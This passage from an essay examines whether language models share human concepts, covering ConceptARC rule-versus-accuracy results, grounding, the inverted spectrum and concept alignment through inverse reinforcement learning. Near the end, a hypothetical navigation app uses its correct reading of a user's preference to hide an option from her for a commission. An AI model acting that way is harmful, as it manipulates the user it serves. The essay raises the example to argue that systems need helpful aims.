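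Researchers rarely know how well a system without the concept would do. They can estimate this by testing systems that certainly lack the concept, such as the networks that Dujmović and colleagues trained to rely on a single pixel, or a program that responds only to backgrounds. Usama and Chang ran a similar check on untrained networks and found them more alike than trained ones.

### Correct answers and the rules behind them

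Another way to test the third premise is to find out which rule produced an answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

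The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as images and as text with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. The models had to produce the grid and state their rule. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the highest and lowest objects. A person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude chose the second-smallest of the digits that appeared least often, and its answer happened to be correct.

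The table gives results for models that could also run Python code. The last column combines the researchers' separate percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver and input | Correct grid | Stated the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73.0% | at least 54% |
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40% |
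| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 beat Claude by 20 points on correct grids but did no better at stating the intended rule. When they were given as images, every model stated the intended rule more often than it produced the correct grid, partly because the models had trouble reading the grid's size. Accuracy can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept with text and understate it with images.

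The human figure in the last column is a minimum, because the researchers collected no rules for wrong answers and could not classify 19% of the rules for correct ones. A fairer comparison uses only correct grids with rules that the researchers could classify. For these grids, people gave the intended rule 91% of the time, and the three models with text gave it 72% to 81% of the time. People's 73% accuracy also counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports a human accuracy of 91% from the original ConceptARC study.

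A stated rule does not directly show how a model found its answer. The rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but a model, like a person, could work out a grid first and describe it afterwards. The rules also varied when the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, and each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

People saw images, not digits, so they could not use the shortcuts that the digits offered. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that other researchers have used scores on the digit version to claim that models reason as people do. They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI-1, a related set of puzzles, after replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". Its accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. This suggests that the model had adapted to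 the usual digits, though some of the drop could be because the symbols were harder to process.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer open models apply a rule to more than one grid, using 1,600 new puzzles on the same concepts, each with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Solving one grid is therefore weak evidence that the model will solve the rest, which is relevant to both the second and third premises. Showing that people are more reliable would still require human scores, since even careful people make occasional mistakes.

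### What would count as understanding

Whether a model that shares a concept with people also understands it depends on what understanding requires. On one account, understanding a concept means being able to use it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a working definition of this kind, in which a concept is a compact set of rules for producing or recognising many instances. On this account, someone who can tell haikus from other poems and write new ones understands what a haiku is, whatever goes on inside them. Behavioural tests can establish this understanding, but only if they cover many uses of the concept. Understanding can also be partial, so a model that defines a concept well but applies it badly understands part of it.

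On a second account, shared understanding requires the right internal structure. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that mutual understanding depends on shared conceptual structure and that fluent language is not enough to show it. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and each meaning would fit everything the linguist observes.

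Looking inside a model may narrow the possibilities. Mondorf and colleagues compared one puzzle with two others, one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different operation. In one middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the first puzzle's representation was closer to that of the puzzle with the same operation 73.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they grouped puzzles by the benchmark's concepts instead, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The model had therefore organised the puzzles more by operation than by the designers' concepts. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model relies on this arrangement to solve them.

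On a third account, understanding a word also requires a connection to experience, which philosophers and cognitive scientists call grounding. People who talk about apples have seen, held and eaten them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and 21 language models listed for abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. The models did reasonably well when they rated properties instead of listing them. The properties a model lists may therefore reflect habits of writing as well as what it has learned.

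A text-only model that used "apple" correctly in every conversation would understand the word if understanding is the ability to use it correctly, but not if understanding requires having encountered an apple. A test of similarity judgements can't decide which account is right, because the disagreement is about what "understanding" should cover.

### The inverted spectrum

The inverted spectrum is a thought experiment that develops Locke's question about whether two people might see colours differently. It shows that two people's experiences could differ even if the relations among those experiences match. Suppose that Ann's experience of a ripe tomato is like Ben's experience of grass, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so they always use the same words.

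Their similarity judgements could match too. Imagine that red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square in that order, so that neighbours are 1 unit apart and opposite corners 1.41 units apart. If red and green change places, they are still 1 unit from yellow and blue and 1.41 units from each other. Ann and Ben would therefore give identical ratings, and representational similarity analysis would show a perfect match.

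Real colours are less symmetrical than a square. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. In the label-free test, GPT-4's colours mostly matched the correct human ones. Asymmetry can rule out a simple swap, because the swapped colours would no longer have the same relations to the others, but it cannot rule out a system that has all the same relations and different experiences, or no experiences at all. A spreadsheet that stored people's colour distances would match their judgements perfectly, though it presumably has no experience of colour.

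Functionalists reply that this missing element doesn't matter for understanding. Functionalism, which Da Pelo and colleagues trace to a 1960 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, defines a mental state by its role, meaning its relations to a system's inputs, outputs and other mental states. Ann and Ben both stop at red lights, pick ripe tomatoes and correct a child who calls grass red. On this view, if their mental states play the same roles, both understand "red", however it looks to each of them. Some functionalists go further and deny that the two could then differ in experience at all.

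Even if this reply is right, a similarity score is not enough to show shared understanding. The spreadsheet contains the right distances but can't use them to choose a tomato or correct a child, so it lacks most of the role that understanding plays in people. A functionalist should also take potemkin failures seriously, because a state that produces correct definitions but not correct uses does not play that role.

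Da Pelo and colleagues object to treating equal performance as evidence of equal mechanisms, which they call the ascription fallacy. They compare AI systems with aeroplanes, which fly by different mechanisms from birds and so don't explain how birds fly. This comparison is a good objection to using a model as a theory of the human mind. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a model understands, because aeroplanes fly even though their mechanisms differ from those of birds.

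### Inferring what a person wants

Shared concepts also matter in practice, because a system that misjudges how a person sees a situation may misjudge what the person wants. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that AI systems must align with people's concepts before they can align with their values. For instance, a person standing in a bike lane may not have noticed it. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

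The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what someone values from what they do. The observer considers possible preferences and calculates how probable each makes the person's behaviour:

P(preference | route) = P(route | preference) × P(preference) / P(route)

In the researchers' example, Alice wants coffee. She can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant, and she prefers the bakery. Sometimes the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant.

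Suppose an observer watches three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and Alice goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. In this invented calculation, she has a 95% chance of going to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach:

| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
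| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

A standard observer assumes that Alice knows what the observer knows, so it uses only the two "yes" rows. If it starts with no opinion about her preference, it ends up 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. An observer that treats all four rows as equally likely at the start ends up about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

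Rane and colleagues tested the two kinds of observer in simple mazes, where light squares, called notches, stood for the unlocked buildings. In two of three mazes, the simulated walker missed its preferred goal because it ignored notches. The standard observer then confidently chose the wrong goal, while the observer that also considered what the walker had noticed chose the right one. When the walker understood notches, the two observers did about equally well.

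The researchers also use a formula from a 2021 paper by Luca Viano and others, which sets an upper limit on how much a mistaken picture of the task can cost:

loss ≤ *γR* / (1 − *γ*)² × *D*

Here *R* is the largest possible reward for one step, *γ* is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous one, and *D* measures how much the person's picture of the task differs from reality. The limit grows with the mismatch, but it can be too loose to be useful. If *R* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and the person wrongly believes that one door is locked, *D* is 2 and the limit is 180, even though no two plans could differ by more than 20. The mazes are therefore better evidence that the problem is real.

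One hundred people then watched the same routes and judged what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In three of the four cases, 98% or 99% inferred the preference correctly. In the hardest case, where the walker ignored notches and preferred the goal that was often out of reach, 70% did. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the observer that accounted for the walker's knowledge, and at 0.76 with those of the standard observer.

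Each of these correlations comes from only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. Participants also read in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about another person's view of a situation when someone points out what that person might have missed, but not how often they do so unprompted.

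The successful observer had similar help, because the researchers had told it that notches were the one thing a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that real situations contain far more possibilities. Whether Alice lacks a concept is also debatable, because she knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't know that this one is unlocked. The observer doesn't have to share her view of the city either. It succeeds by knowing about the building and recognising that she doesn't. The example supports the claim that inferring someone's values can require an accurate model of how they see their situation, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

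### Why shared concepts do not ensure shared aims

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what Alice values, but what a system does with that estimate depends on its own objective. A navigation app that infers she prefers the bakery could tell her about the unlocked building. An app that earns a commission from the restaurant could use the same inference to keep the building off her map. Both apps have the same concepts and the same correct estimate of her preference, which make the second app more effective at working against her.

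People can also understand others without wanting to help them. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand what the victim hopes for and fears. Rane and colleagues point out in *Concept Alignment* that people disagree strongly, and often violently, about values, although they see the world in largely similar ways. Concept alignment can remove one source of error when a system is trying to help someone, but designers still have to give the system the aim of helping and test whether it acts on that aim.
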